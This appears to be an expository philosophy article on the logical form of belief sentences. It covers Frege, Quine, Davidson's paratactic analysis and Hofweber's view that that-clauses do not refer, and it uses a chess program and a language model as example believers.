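# Belief sentences about animals and machines: relational and substitutional analyses

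## Belief sentences and the three questions about them

A belief ascription is a sentence used to report what someone or something believes. In English it normally has a subject, the verb "believes" and a that-clause, which is "that" followed by a sentence. "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "The dog believes that its owner is at the door" are both belief ascriptions. The that-clause gives the content of the belief, which is what the believer believes, as distinct from the state of believing it. Two people who believe that the earth moves are in separate states with the same content.

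Philosophers have disagreed about how such sentences work since Gottlob Frege raised a puzzle about them in 1892. On the most common view "believes" resembles "loves" or "owns". It expresses a relation between a believer and an object, and the sentence refers to both. This is the relational analysis. Most of its defenders take the object to be a proposition, an abstract object that different believers can share and that is true or false. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, kept the relation but proposed a different object. Thomas Hofweber (2016), in *From Remnants to Things, and Back Again*, denies that the that-clause refers to anything. Their disagreement bears on animals and machines because speakers report the beliefs of a dog or a computer program in the same words that they use for people. Take two such reports:

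- The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger.
- The language model believes that Paris is the capital of France.

(A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict and produce text.) Philosophers dispute whether either sentence is literally true. We can study the structure of these sentences without settling that dispute, because the same puzzles arise for sentences about people.

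### Two terms for one object

An expression refers to an object when it stands for that object in a sentence. For example, "Paris" refers to Paris. A singular term is an expression used to refer to one object, such as a name, a demonstrative like "this", or, on many accounts, a description like "the white queen". Davidson holds that if an expression works as a singular term in a sentence, one can replace it with any other singular term for the same object without changing whether the sentence is true. He treats this rule as part of what "singular term" means, so if a replacement does change whether the sentence is true, the original expression was not working as a singular term for that object.

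Suppose the program is playing on a wooden set and Anna carved its white queen. "The white queen" and "the piece Anna carved" then refer to the same object, so if "The white queen stands on d5" is true, "The piece Anna carved stands on d5" is true too. In a belief ascription, swapping one phrase for the other can make a true sentence false, which is called substitution failure. The program has a record of which piece stands on which square but no information about Anna. "The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger" may well be true, while "The chess program believes that the piece Anna carved is in danger" seems false.

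Swapping two names for the same thing can change whether people accept a belief sentence, just as swapping two descriptions can. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, is Lois Lane, who does not realise that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Most people accept "Lois believes that Superman is strong" and reject "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong". Davidson points out that predicates raise the same problem. An inferior planet is one that orbits closer to the sun than the earth does, and only Venus and Mercury do. So "is an inferior planet" and "is identical with Venus or with Mercury" are true of exactly the same things. Yet someone can say that Venus is an inferior planet without saying that Venus is identical with Venus or with Mercury.

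Given Davidson's test, the failure can only be apparent, and he allows two explanations of it. Either the sentence has a different structure from the one it appears to have, or the words in the that-clause do not refer to what they seem to refer to. Philosophers known as Naive Russellians instead deny that the truth value changes. They hold that a name contributes only its bearer to the content, so "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true. Most of them add that the sentence is misleading because it suggests that Lois would accept the words "Clark Kent is strong", which she would not. "John is sober today" is misleading in the same way about a man who is always sober. They need not extend this treatment to Anna's carving, because on Bertrand Russell's theory two descriptions of one object can yield different propositions. Nobody denies that exchanging the terms seems to turn a truth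 into a falsehood, and any analysis has to explain at least that appearance.

### Something both believe

Suppose that Anna, like the language model, believes that Paris is the capital of France. It follows that there is something they both believe. This inference looks as secure as the one from "Dave loves Laura and Gabriel likes Laura" to "There is somebody whom Dave loves and Gabriel likes", which Felappi uses to introduce the relational analysis in *Propositional Attitude Predicates and ‘That’-Clauses*. The inference would still be valid if Anna spoke Hungarian and no English. Moltmann (2013), in *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*, counts "John and Bill think the same thing" as a valid conclusion even when John and Bill speak different languages.

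The relational analysis accounts for this with very little machinery. Write B for "believes", m for the language model, a for Anna, and c for whatever object "that Paris is the capital of France" refers to:

B(m, c)
B(a, c)
Therefore there is an x such that B(m, x) and B(a, x).

This pattern is valid in elementary logic. So is the argument from "Anna believes everything the model believes" and the sample sentence to "Anna believes that Paris is the capital of France".

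It is less clear how much the inference proves. Felappi divides the standard view into three theses: that verbs like "believes" express relations, that that-clauses are singular terms, and that they denote propositions. She argues that inferences of this kind support only the thesis about the verb. "Dave loves a girl; Gabriel loves everything Dave loves; so Gabriel loves a girl" is also valid, although "a girl" is not a singular term. She defends the thesis about singular terms on other evidence. A more general doubt is whether a common feature implies a common object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* gives the usual reply to such arguments, which is that two red things have in common that both are red, but it does not follow that there is a further entity, redness, to which both are related.

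Much therefore depends on the word "something". Like "everything" and "nothing", it is a quantifier, an expression that generalises over cases instead of picking out one. Logicians explain quantifiers in two ways.

On the usual explanation, a quantifier ranges over a domain of objects. "Something on the board is wooden" is true if at least one object on the board is wooden, whether or not anyone has a word for that object. On the substitutional explanation, a statement with "something" is true if replacing "something" with at least one suitable expression gives a true sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing Hofweber, gives an example where the results differ. Someone who has forgotten the name of Fred's favourite detective, Sherlock Holmes, says "Fred admires some detective". If Fred admires no real detective, the statement is false on the usual explanation, since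 Holmes does not exist. It is true on the substitutional one, because "Fred admires Sherlock Holmes" is true. A statement can also be true only on the usual explanation, if the one object that makes it true is something like a pebble that no expression refers to.

If "There is something both believe" quantifies over objects, it is true only if Anna and the language model stand in the belief relation to the same object. If the quantifier is substitutional, all that is required is a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", that makes both "Anna believes that …" and "The language model believes that …" true when it fills the gap. Hofweber contrasts "Everything he believes is true" with "Everything he eats is tasty". In his view, "everything" can be used either to make a claim about a domain of things, such as food, or to endorse every instance of a generalisation. The second use is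 his internal reading, which is close to substitutional quantification but not identical to it.

### Form, propositions and the believer's state

Three questions about belief ascriptions are easy to confuse, because a single theory often answers all of them at once.

One question concerns logical form, the structure on which a sentence's truth or falsity depends. Davidson requires an account of logical form to show how the truth or falsity of every sentence in a language results from a finite vocabulary and a finite number of ways of combining it, since otherwise a creature with finite powers could not understand the language. Almost any declarative sentence can fill the gap in "The language model believes that …", so nobody could learn the resulting sentences one at a time. The words in the that-clause must therefore have some structure that matters to truth. Yet substitution failure suggests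 that the familiar structure does not operate there, and Davidson calls this conflict a paradox. The question of form includes whether "that Paris is the capital of France" is a singular term. This is a question about English, and the kind of evidence linguists use could in principle help answer it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The form of belief sentences does not by itself settle whether propositions exist. Someone could consistently hold that belief ascriptions purport to report relations to propositions, that there are no propositions, and that every belief ascription is therefore literally false, though the encyclopedia calls this "a bitter pill to swallow". Conversely, Moltmann allows that the phrase "the proposition that Paris is the capital of France"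 may refer to a proposition, but she denies that the that-clause on its own refers to anything.

The remaining question is what condition of the believer makes the ascription true. It needs separate treatment because of John Perry's distinction between what someone believes and how they believe it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. When Anna and Ben each think "I am hungry", they are in the same kind of state, but the contents differ because Anna's belief is about Anna and Ben's is about Ben. Ben can also believe what Anna believes while in a different state, by looking at her and thinking "She is hungry". Perry was writing about people, so applying the distinction to machines goes beyond his argument. If it does apply, the content in the chess sentence doesn't determine how the program works internally. The program might store a sentence about the queen, keep a number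 in a table of threatened pieces, or work out the threat again at every move.

The four philosophers who matter most here differ on form and propositions. Frege held that words after "believes that" change their reference and refer to their customary sense, the way they ordinarily present an object. "The white queen" and "the piece Anna carved" present the same piece in different ways. For Frege, the belief is a relation to a thought, his word for a proposition, and thoughts exist whether or not anyone thinks them.

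W. V. Quine did not believe in propositions, and one of his proposals was to replace "believes that" with "believes-true", a relation to a sentence in quotation marks. In *Word and Object* (1960), as Davidson reports, Quine found doing without objects of belief as appealing as any alternative. "Believes-that-the-white-queen-is-in-danger" would then be one unbroken predicate, true or false of a believer. This analysis avoids substitution failure because the predicate has no parts to exchange. But it also blocks the inference to "There is something both believe" and removes the structure that Davidson thinks a learnable language must have.

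Davidson proposes that "believes" relates the believer to an utterance, the one the speaker makes right after the word "that". He argued for this analysis of "said that" in a 1968 paper and suggested it as a guide to analysing belief sentences. He makes no use of propositions. He argues that if several reports that differ in meaning can be equally correct reports of one remark, then meanings lack the sharp boundaries they would need as entities. Hofweber holds that the that-clause specifies the content of a belief without referring to it. He distinguishes two readings of "Are there propositions?" On the internal reading, the answer is trivially yes, because it follows from any truth. If Fido is a dog, then there is something true, namely that Fido is a dog. On the other reading, the question is about a domain of objects, and his theory implies that the answer is no.

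### Quine's other sense of "relational"

The word "relational" has a different use that comes from Quine's article "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes" (1956). In his example, as retold in Salmon's *Relational Belief* (1995), a man called Ralph believes that someone is a spy. This could mean only that Ralph thinks there are spies, which Quine called the notional sense, or that he has a particular person in mind, which Quine called the relational sense. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes that he is a spy. The man is Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom Ralph also remembers from the beach and believes is not a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that he saw the same man both times. Quine introduced a wording for the relational sense, roughly "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy", which stays true whichever term for Ortcutt one uses.

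The chess sentence can be read relationally in this way. If Anna's father says to a friend, "The program believes that the piece Anna carved is in danger", the friend may accept the remark. They use the description to pick out the piece for each other, without implying that the program has information about Anna. On this reading, replacing one term with another for the same piece does not change whether the sentence is true. The puzzle about substitution concerns the other reading, on which the words after "that" must fit the information the program has.

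A relational belief in Quine's sense relates a believer to the thing the belief is about, here a piece of carved wood. On the relational analysis, a belief relates a believer to what it believes, and this applies to notional beliefs too. Ralph's belief that there are spies is about nobody in particular, but most relational analysts still treat it as a relation to a proposition. The phrase "object of belief" can cause the same confusion between what a belief is about and what is believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions* uses it for what is believed, so a belief that Ford pardoned Nixon is about Ford and Nixon but has a proposition as its object. Likewise, the language model's belief, if it has one, is about Paris and France, but Davidson and Hofweber dispute the existence of an object in the second sense, not the existence of Paris or France.

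## Davidson's analysis: belief as a relation to an utterance

Davidson's model sentence is "Galileo said that the earth moves", an example of indirect discourse, which reports what someone said without quoting them. He notes that "Galileo said that" can be a complete sentence, as when one person admires a witty remark and another replies "Whistler said that", using "that" to refer to the remark. Davidson proposes that "that" works the same way in the longer sentence, except that it refers to the words that follow it, "the earth moves". He reaches this proposal by asking what a theory of truth must do and rejecting analyses that fail to do it.

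### What a theory of truth must do

Davidson takes the pattern for his finite theory of a language from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of Tarski's kind has a finite list of axioms. From them one can prove, for each sentence of the language, a statement of this form:

s is true if and only if p

Here s is a description of the sentence, and p states the condition under which it is true. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the idea with a small piece of French. These are four of his axioms, slightly simplified:

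- "Jean" refers to John.
- "Marie" refers to Mary.
- A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if what the first name refers to loves what the second refers to.
- "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.

These axioms imply that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. The negation axiom also applies to sentences that already contain a negation, so the four axioms cover infinitely many sentences.

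Like negation, "Galileo said that" turns any sentence into a longer one, but the same kind of axiom will not work for it. The truth of a negation depends only on whether the negated sentence is true. Galileo said some true things but not others, so the truth of "The earth moves" does not determine whether he said it.

Feldman (1975), in *Non-propositional analyses of belief*, objects to treating "that the earth moves" as a simple name of a proposition, because English would then have infinitely many simple names, and nobody could learn them all. Knowing the words "lions" and "exist" would also be no more help in understanding "that lions exist" than knowing "nix" and "on" is in understanding "Nixon". Davidson himself first met the difficulty in belief sentences. According to Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, he was writing about Rudolf Carnap's semantics when he came to doubt that Carnap's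 or Frege's treatment of these sentences could belong to a finite theory.

### The analyses Davidson rejects

One analysis puts the words after "said that" inside invisible quotation marks, so that the report relates Galileo to a sentence. Most accounts treat a quotation as a name without parts, and a finite theory cannot cover infinitely many such names. Davidson notes that a quotation can instead be treated as a description that spells out the sentence letter by letter. A finite theory can cover these descriptions because the alphabet is finite.

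But the same words can mean different things in different languages. Davidson's example, "Empedokles liebt", means in German that Empedocles loves, but sounds like the English "Empedocles leapt", which is what legend says he did on Mount Etna. The report must therefore specify the language. If "said that" contains a reference to English, the French "dit que" does not translate it. If the reporter refers instead to "the language of this very report", a French translation will refer to French while still naming an English sentence, so it will be false. Davidson adds that philosophers who bring in languages to avoid propositions gain little, because it is no clearer when two languages are the same than when two propositions are.

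Frege's theory, on which words after "said that" refer to their customary sense, has difficulty with reports that contain other reports. In "Laplace said that Galileo said that the earth moves", the words "the earth" stand inside two reports, and a speaker can always add a third. Davidson objects that on Frege's theory an expression can refer to infinitely many entities in different contexts, and that no rule derives its reference in longer sentences from its reference in shorter ones. Alonzo Church, a logician who developed Frege's theory, constructed languages for it with infinitely many primitive expressions, which also rules out a finite theory.

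Carnap used only two levels, the extension of an expression (for a name, the thing it stands for) and its intension, which is roughly its meaning. Davidson sketches a theory along these lines in which every name refers to an intension and a special function maps the intension back to the thing. He grants that this theory might meet all his requirements, but he rejects it because it treats meanings as definite entities, and he accepts Quine's argument that they are not.

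Quine's argument rests on the indeterminacy of translation, the thesis that two ways of translating a speaker can fit all the facts equally well but give translations that differ in meaning. Davidson argues that this can happen between speakers of the same language. Suppose a man says "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator". We would naturally report that he said that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. He then explains that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. Eventually it becomes better to report that he said that there is an orange in the refrigerator. Before that point, we can hold either that he uses "hippopotamus" in the usual way and has strange beliefs, or that he has ordinary beliefs and uses the word strangely. Davidson claims that over some stretch of the conversation nothing decides between these views,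 even in principle. If so, both reports are equally correct, and there is no definite answer to which proposition the man asserted.

Davidson's 1968 case against a Carnap-style theory depends on this argument. A philosopher who thinks that some fact about a speaker always settles what he meant can accept Davidson's demand for a finite theory and still treat saying and believing as relations to propositions.

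Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, avoided propositions with an analysis close to Quine's unbroken predicate. He analysed "Galileo said that the earth moves" as "Galileo made a that-the-earth-moves utterance", where the hyphenated phrase is a single predicate of utterances. Unlike Quine's version, this preserves the inference to "Galileo said something", since it still mentions an utterance. Davidson rejects both analyses because there are infinitely many such predicates, and a theory of truth would have to treat each as unrelated to the rest.

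Davidson thinks that another proposal, which Quine considered and passed over, is nearly right. It fixes the meaning of the quoted words by their speaker and time instead of by a language. On this proposal, "Galileo said that the earth moves" means that Galileo uttered a sentence that meant for him what "The earth moves" now means for the person reporting him. The remaining flaw is the quotation marks, because a reporter who only quotes "The earth moves" mentions the sentence without saying it, and so has not said what Galileo said.

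### "Galileo said that. The earth moves."

Davidson's remedy is for the reporter to say the words. He calls two people samesayers when an utterance by one of them matches an utterance by the other in content. If Galileo says "Eppur si muove" and an English speaker says "The earth moves", they are samesayers, although they have used different languages. To report Galileo, then, the English speaker needs to make a matching utterance and refer to it. With "∃x" for "there is an x such that", Davidson's first version is:

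The earth moves.
∃x (Galileo's utterance x and my last utterance make us samesayers)

He abbreviates the second line to "Galileo said that". He then puts it first, so that the hearer knows the purpose of the other sentence in advance:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

Removing the full stop gives the ordinary English sentence. Davidson cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which traces the conjunction "that" to a demonstrative pronoun pointing to the clause after it. The proposal is known as the paratactic analysis, after parataxis, the placing of sentences side by side without a connecting word.

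The singular term that follows "said" is the word "that" alone. It refers to an utterance, which is one particular act of speaking or writing by the reporter, and not to a proposition or to the sentence "The earth moves", which anyone can utter. The whole that-clause does not refer to anything. It is not a unit in logical form, because its first word belongs to one sentence and the remaining words to another. Davidson agrees with other relational analysts that "said" expresses a relation, but he rejects the thesis, which Felappi defends, that that-clauses are singular terms.

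Lepore and Loewer (1989), in *You Can Say That Again*, write the analysis in a notation that makes the separation visible:

∃u (U(Galileo, u) & SS(u, that)) [The earth moves.]

"U(Galileo, u)" means that Galileo made utterance u, and "SS" stands for the samesaying relation. The bracketed utterance gives the demonstrative "that" something to refer to but is not part of the claim about Galileo, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indirect quotation* explains.

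This analysis explains why substitution can fail. The earth is the third planet from the sun, so swapping the two terms cannot change the truth value of the bracketed sentence. But it produces a new utterance, "The third planet from the sun moves", which "that" now refers to, and Galileo may never have said anything that matches it. In the same way, "That is white" can go from true to false when the speaker stops pointing at snow and points at coal. The rule about singular terms still holds, because "the earth" does not occur in the sentence whose truth value changed.

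The words after "that" also keep the reference they have everywhere else. Davidson calls this view "semantic innocence" and thinks that philosophers lost it with Frege. Lepore and Loewer point out that it makes it easier to explain how a hearer who trusts both the reporter and Galileo can learn from the report that the earth moves. She understands the bracketed sentence in the ordinary way, and since it matches what Galileo said, she can rely on it as she would rely on him.

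Davidson leaves samesaying largely unexplained, treating the judgement that two utterances match as an unanalysed part of the meaning of "said". Lepore and Loewer offer a partial account, on which utterances samesay each other when people who understand them could get the same information from them. If Barbarella says "I am hungry", a speaker who points at her and says "She is hungry" samesays her, while a speaker who repeats "I am hungry" does not. Lepore and Loewer accept that samesaying may be impossible to define in other terms. Because samesaying is a match between utterances and not a shared meaning, Davidson can allow that two reports of the man with the refrigerator both match what he said.

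### From saying to believing

Davidson extended the analysis to belief in "Thought and Talk" (1975; Portuguese translation *Pensamento e fala*, 2013). In his example, one person says "Snow is white" and another adds "I believe that too", using "that" to refer to the first person's utterance. Even if the first person was being sarcastic, the listener can answer "But I believe that". This is possible because of what Davidson calls the autonomy of meaning: once people understand a sentence, they can utter it for almost any purpose, including to describe what somebody believes. A speaker can say "Snow is white" without asserting it and add "He believes that", or reverse the order and say "He believes that snow is white".

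The difficulty is that the believer may never have said anything of the kind. In a report of speech there are two utterances to compare, but in a belief ascription there may be only the speaker's own. Davidson considers the suggestion that "Jones believes that snow is white" means that Jones would be speaking honestly if he uttered a translation of "Snow is white". This would make believing a disposition to speak, and it would follow at once that only language users have beliefs. Davidson declines to take this route. He holds that the ascription describes Jones's state of mind directly. It is the state of someone who could honestly assert "Snow is white" if he spoke English, but nothing in the paratactic analysis prevents a creature without language from being in it. (Elsewhere in the essay he argues on other grounds that belief does require language.)

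Davidson analyses belief as a relation to an utterance, but he warns against calling the utterance the object of the attitude. Galileo did not believe an English utterance made centuries after his death. The speaker uses the utterance to specify Galileo's state, much as a decorator might specify a wall's colour by holding up a matching card and saying "The wall is that colour", even though the card is not part of the wall.

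The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through several paraphrases of "Galileo believed that the Earth moves" and ends with one on which Galileo was in some belief state with the same content as the speaker's next utterance. Lepore and Loewer adopt a similar analysis in answer to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. He had objected that some beliefs never find expression in words, so that "Galileo believed something" can be true although no actual utterance gives the content of his belief. Lepore and Loewer put a state where the analysis of "said" had Galileo's utterance:

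∃s (B(Galileo, s) & SS(s, that)) [The earth moves.]

"B(Galileo, s)" means that s is a belief state of Galileo's, for example an event of neurons firing. "Galileo believes something" then requires only that he has such a state. This answers Schiffer, but it goes further than Davidson did in 1975 because it assumes that there are particular states with content and that a brain state can samesay an utterance. Lepore and Loewer regard the second assumption as uncontroversial. Davidson denied that believing relates a thinker to objects in the mind, so their formula is one development of his proposal rather than a restatement.

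### The chess program

Davidson developed the analysis for people, and applying it to a machine is a further step. The chess sentence becomes:

The chess program believes that. The white queen is in danger.

In Lepore and Loewer's notation:

∃s (B(the program, s) & SS(s, that)) [The white queen is in danger.]

On this version, the ascription is true if the program has a belief state whose content matches the speaker's utterance. The speaker supplies all the English. The program need not know English, have produced any words, or contain a sentence about a queen. If someone reports its belief in Hungarian, the same state has to match a Hungarian utterance instead. The speaker's utterance does not have to be true. A program with a faulty record of the board might believe that the queen is in danger when it is safe.

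The analysis does not show whether any state of the program is a belief state, or which utterances such a state would match. These questions are separate, since someone might agree that a state of the program carries the information that the queen is in danger and still deny that it is a belief. Reports of speech do not raise that difficulty. "The language model said that Paris is the capital of France" requires only that the model produced an utterance matching the reporter's, so a person who counts printed text as an utterance can accept the sentence but reject it when "believes" replaces "said".

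Substitution works here as it did in the Galileo example. A speaker who says "The chess program believes that the piece Anna carved is in danger" refers to a new utterance. The program has no information about Anna, so its state presumably doesn't match that utterance. The logical form explains how the truth value can change without breaking the rule for singular terms. Whether it changes in this case depends on whether the state and the utterance match, which the analysis leaves to speakers to judge.

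The hippopotamus example has a counterpart in chess. Suppose the program detects that a black bishop can capture the white queen and moves the queen away. One observer says the program believes that the queen is in danger, and another says it believes that the bishop can take the queen. These ascriptions differ in meaning, since a queen can be in danger from other pieces. If Davidson is right about indeterminacy, both may be correct, and no fact about the program need make one of them the exact statement of its belief. An analysis that relates the program to a proposition has to specify whether the program believes one of these two propositions, both, or a third that neither observer has stated.

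### Objections and replies

Hoeltje notes in *Logical Form* that linguists widely use Davidson's account of sentences about actions, while his paratactic analysis of indirect discourse has had less influence. Lepore and Loewer, who defend the paratactic analysis, concede that it has not won general acceptance.

One of the main objections in *Indirect Discourse and Quotation* (2022) is that speakers take "Galileo said that the earth moves" to be one sentence, whereas Davidson analyzes it as two logically independent ones. Davidson accepts this consequence and calls it the novel point on which everything depends. The dictionary's history of "that" gives him some support, but a word's origin does not establish its present function. English speakers can also leave the word out and say "Galileo said the earth moves", so Davidson would have to treat the demonstrative as present but unspoken.

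Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of language, and Schiffer are among the critics who find the analysis logically too weak. Consider an argument whose premise and conclusion are the same:

Galileo said that the earth moves.
Therefore Galileo said that the earth moves.

On Davidson's analysis, the two occurrences of "that" refer to different utterances, so the argument is not valid by its form, even though it seems clearly valid. The argument from "Galileo said that the earth moves" and "The earth moves" to "Galileo said something true" is not valid by its form either.

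Lepore and Loewer reply that these arguments have unstated premises. The argument that repeats a sentence needs the premise that the two utterances of "The earth moves" samesay each other, and the principle that whatever matches one matches the other. The argument about truth needs the premise that the utterance referred to is true if and only if the earth moves. Anyone who understands English and attends to the arguments knows these things, which would explain why the arguments seem valid.

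They also argue that propositional theories have the opposite fault, because each makes some bad argument valid. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), then someone who says that the earth moves also says that the earth moves and that it either is or is not raining, since the two claims are true in the same worlds. On Frege's theory, someone who says that bachelors are unmarried males has said that bachelors are bachelors. If propositions are built out of objects and properties, someone who says that Cicero is Cicero has said that Cicero is Tully, which is another name for the same Roman. The comparison weakens the objection to Davidson's analysis but doesn't fully answer it, because people usually notice when two uses of "that" refer to different things, and nobody notices such a shift in the argument about Galileo.

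Because the analysis separates the two sentences, a person could know that "Galileo said that" is true, and know which utterance "that" refers to, without understanding the utterance. She would then know that Galileo said that the earth moves without knowing what he said. Lepore and Loewer admit that this follows but argue that it is not absurd. In their example, a man wanders into a physics lecture and afterwards reports that the speaker said that he and his colleagues had conducted three tests of Bell's inequalities. The man adds that he has no idea what Bell's inequalities are. His report seems true, and he seems to know that it is. But he understands most of the words in it, so the example does not make it easier to accept that a hearer could have such knowledge while understanding none of the words after "that", as the analysis allows.

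Other critics object that the analysis mentions an English utterance. The original sentence seems to be about Galileo and the earth, and Galileo could seemingly have said that the earth moves even if nobody had ever spoken English. Lepore and Loewer answer that a speaker can refer to an actual utterance while describing a situation in which it does not exist. Here the speaker claims that Galileo could have made an utterance that matches the actual one, even if the actual one had never existed.

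A similar answer accounts for translation, which the quotation theory could not explain. Suppose Laplace says in French that Galileo said that the earth moves, and an English speaker reports the same thing in English. Each speaker refers to an utterance in his own language. Lepore and Loewer hold that the two reports still samesay each other, because each gives its audience the same information about Galileo.

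Brian Loar argues that the paratactic analysis fails when one report contains another, an objection Lepore and Loewer take from Schiffer. Take "Laplace said that Galileo said that the earth moves". On this analysis, the inner "that" refers to an English utterance of "The earth moves". Loar assumes, roughly, that when a reporter uses a term for some object in stating what a person said, the report is true only if that person also referred to the object. Laplace never referred to the English utterance, so the report should be false on this analysis, even though it may well be true.

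Lepore and Loewer reject Loar's assumption. Suppose Barbarella points at a Saab 900 and says "I want a car like that". A friend can point at a different Saab 900 and correctly report, "Barbarella said that she wants a car like that". Lepore and Loewer add that the purpose of a report explains why the reference should change. Laplace's own utterance is long gone, and an audience without French could not have understood it, so the reporter supplies one that the audience does understand. The reply also applies to "Anna believes that the program believes that the white queen is in danger". Anna need not have referred to, or heard, the speaker's words.

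Pronouns whose reference depends on a word outside the clause present a harder problem. Take "Every chess program believes that its queen is in danger". Divided in Davidson's way, this becomes "Every chess program believes that. Its queen is in danger." In the second sentence, "its" is no longer connected to "every chess program". Each program's belief concerns a different queen, but the speaker has made only one utterance, and there is no single queen for it to be about. Quine's relational sense of belief raises the same difficulty, since "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" also links a word outside the clause to a position inside it. In 1975 Davidson acknowledged that his analysis has trouble with quantifiers that reach into the content sentence. He said he thought the trouble could be overcome, but did not show how. Lepore and Loewer expressly leave such reports out of their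 defence and call the problems of extending the analysis to them formidable.

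## Hofweber's claim that that-clauses do not refer

Davidson's analysis does without propositions, but in it the word "that" still refers to an object, the speaker's next utterance. Hofweber holds that neither "that" nor the clause it introduces refers to anything. In "The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger", "the chess program" refers to the program, and the that-clause specifies what the program believes.

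Other English phrases also give information without referring to an object. Hofweber (2007), in *Innocent Statements and Their Metaphysically Loaded Counterparts*, gives the example "Softly is how Mary spoke". Here "softly" specifies how Mary spoke but does not seem to pick out any object. On Hofweber's view, a that-clause likewise specifies what someone believes without picking anything out. It therefore differs from "Sherlock Holmes", which functions as a name although nobody bears it. Trueman (2020) explains in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth* that, on this view, that-clauses do not even purport to refer.

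### Schiffer's two positions

Hofweber took the idea from *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) by Stephen Schiffer, the critic who objected to Davidson that some beliefs never find expression in words. Schiffer's argument concerns compositional semantics, a theory that works out the meaning of every sentence from its words and the way they are combined. As Hofweber reports it, the argument runs as follows:

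1. If English has a compositional semantics, that theory must treat "believes" as a relation between a believer and whatever the that-clause refers to.
2. The words in the clause must then determine what the clause refers to.
3. None of the available accounts of how they could do this works.
4. So English has no compositional semantics, and that-clauses do not refer.

Schiffer thus gave up a requirement much like the one Davidson had based his analysis on. He instead offered an account of how people understand a language without a compositional semantics. He treated the quantifier in sentences like "There is something both believe" as substitutional.

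By the time of *The Things We Mean* (2003), Schiffer had come to hold that that-clauses do refer to propositions. He still thought that nobody could construct these propositions from the things that the words in the clause refer to. He now concluded that they are objects of their own kind, which he called pleonastic propositions. Their existence is supposed to follow from trivial steps like this one:

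Fido is a dog.
Therefore that Fido is a dog is true.

Schiffer calls this a something-from-nothing transformation, because the premise mentions only a dog while the conclusion appears to mention a proposition too. He adds the condition that, roughly, accepting the new objects must not let us prove anything about other things that we could not prove before. Hofweber (2006), in *Schiffer's New Theory of Propositions*, warns that it is hard to predict whether propositions meet this condition, because accepting them introduces the notion of truth, and some theories of truth do let us prove more.

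Schiffer explained his change of mind by asking about his earlier theory, "if that was the solution, then what the hell was the problem?" He imagined his earlier and later selves debating properties. Both agree that Fido has the property of being a dog, and they disagree only about whether properties exist. Schiffer could not see what this disagreement amounted to. He also thought that whatever makes statements about properties and propositions true would be enough to establish that those things exist.

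In *From Remnants to Things, and Back Again* (written in 2006, published in 2016), Hofweber answers Schiffer that two people can agree about which sentences are true and still disagree about what the words in them do. For example, philosophers who dispute whether names are disguised descriptions accept the same ordinary sentences containing names. Hofweber adds that if Schiffer's two theories did not really differ, Schiffer would have had no reason to exchange one for the other.

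### Semantic values and referents

Hofweber agrees with Schiffer's 1987 conclusion but rejects the argument for it. He thinks the argument confuses what an expression refers to with its semantic value, which is whatever a theory assigns to the expression to work out when sentences containing it are true. Many theories assign a semantic value to every word, including "very" and "most", which do not refer to anything.

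Even when an expression refers, its semantic value may be something other than its referent. In "Peter and some woman arrived", "some woman" does not refer to a particular woman, so a theory might assign it the set of properties that at least one woman has. To combine "Peter" with "some woman", the theory gives "Peter" a value of the same kind, the set of all Peter's properties. The sentence is true if the property of having arrived belongs to both sets. But "Peter" still refers to Peter, not to a set of properties.

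The same distinction applies to that-clauses. Linguists commonly assign a that-clause a function, called a proposition, that yields "true" or "false" for each possible situation. Hofweber can accept such a theory, and even that it must assign a relation to "believes". The theory would show how the words in a belief ascription determine when the ascription is true, but not that a speaker who utters it refers to the function. Trueman points out that linguists often assign the same functions to ordinary sentences, and nobody infers from this that "The white queen is in danger" is a singular term.

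Schiffer's argument therefore fails even if he was right that nobody can give a compositional semantics for belief ascriptions, because a that-clause might refer to something that its words do not determine. A successful compositional theory would also leave open whether that-clauses refer. If Hofweber is right, Davidson's demand for a finite theory leaves this open too, because a theory could meet it by giving that-clauses semantic values without treating any part of them as a referring expression. Davidson would still object if those values were meanings, because he denies that meanings are definite entities.

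### "Fears that" and "fears the proposition that"

To decide whether that-clauses refer, Hofweber asks whether they behave as referring expressions do. His test is the one Davidson uses for singular terms, except that Hofweber replaces the whole that-clause instead of a word inside it. His argument has four premises:

1. If that-clauses refer, "that Slovenia will win the World Cup" refers to the proposition that Slovenia will win the World Cup.
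2. "The proposition that Slovenia will win the World Cup" refers to the same proposition.
3. Replacing a referring expression with another that refers to the same thing does not change whether a sentence is true, as long as the result is grammatical.
4. "Jane fears that Slovenia will win the World Cup" can be true when "Jane fears the proposition that Slovenia will win the World Cup" is false.

It follows that that-clauses do not refer. The fourth premise is easy to accept. Someone who fears that Slovenia will win is worried about football, whereas someone who fears the proposition that Slovenia will win is afraid of an abstract object, a condition Hofweber calls proposition phobia. Other verbs behave like "fears". *Content and Theme in Attitude Ascriptions* (2018) gives the example of Holmes, who may suspect that Moriarty has returned without suspecting the proposition that Moriarty has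 returned.

Schiffer denies the principle behind the third premise. Suppose that Pavarotti is the greatest tenor. "The Italian singer Pavarotti never sings Wagner" is grammatical, but "The Italian singer the greatest tenor never sings Wagner" is not. Hofweber replies that this is a different kind of failure, because two expressions can refer to the same man and still differ grammatically. Here the second "the" clashes with the first. "My hero the greatest tenor" avoids the clash and is grammatical. Both sentences about Jane are grammatical, so Schiffer's example doesn't explain how one could be true and the other false.

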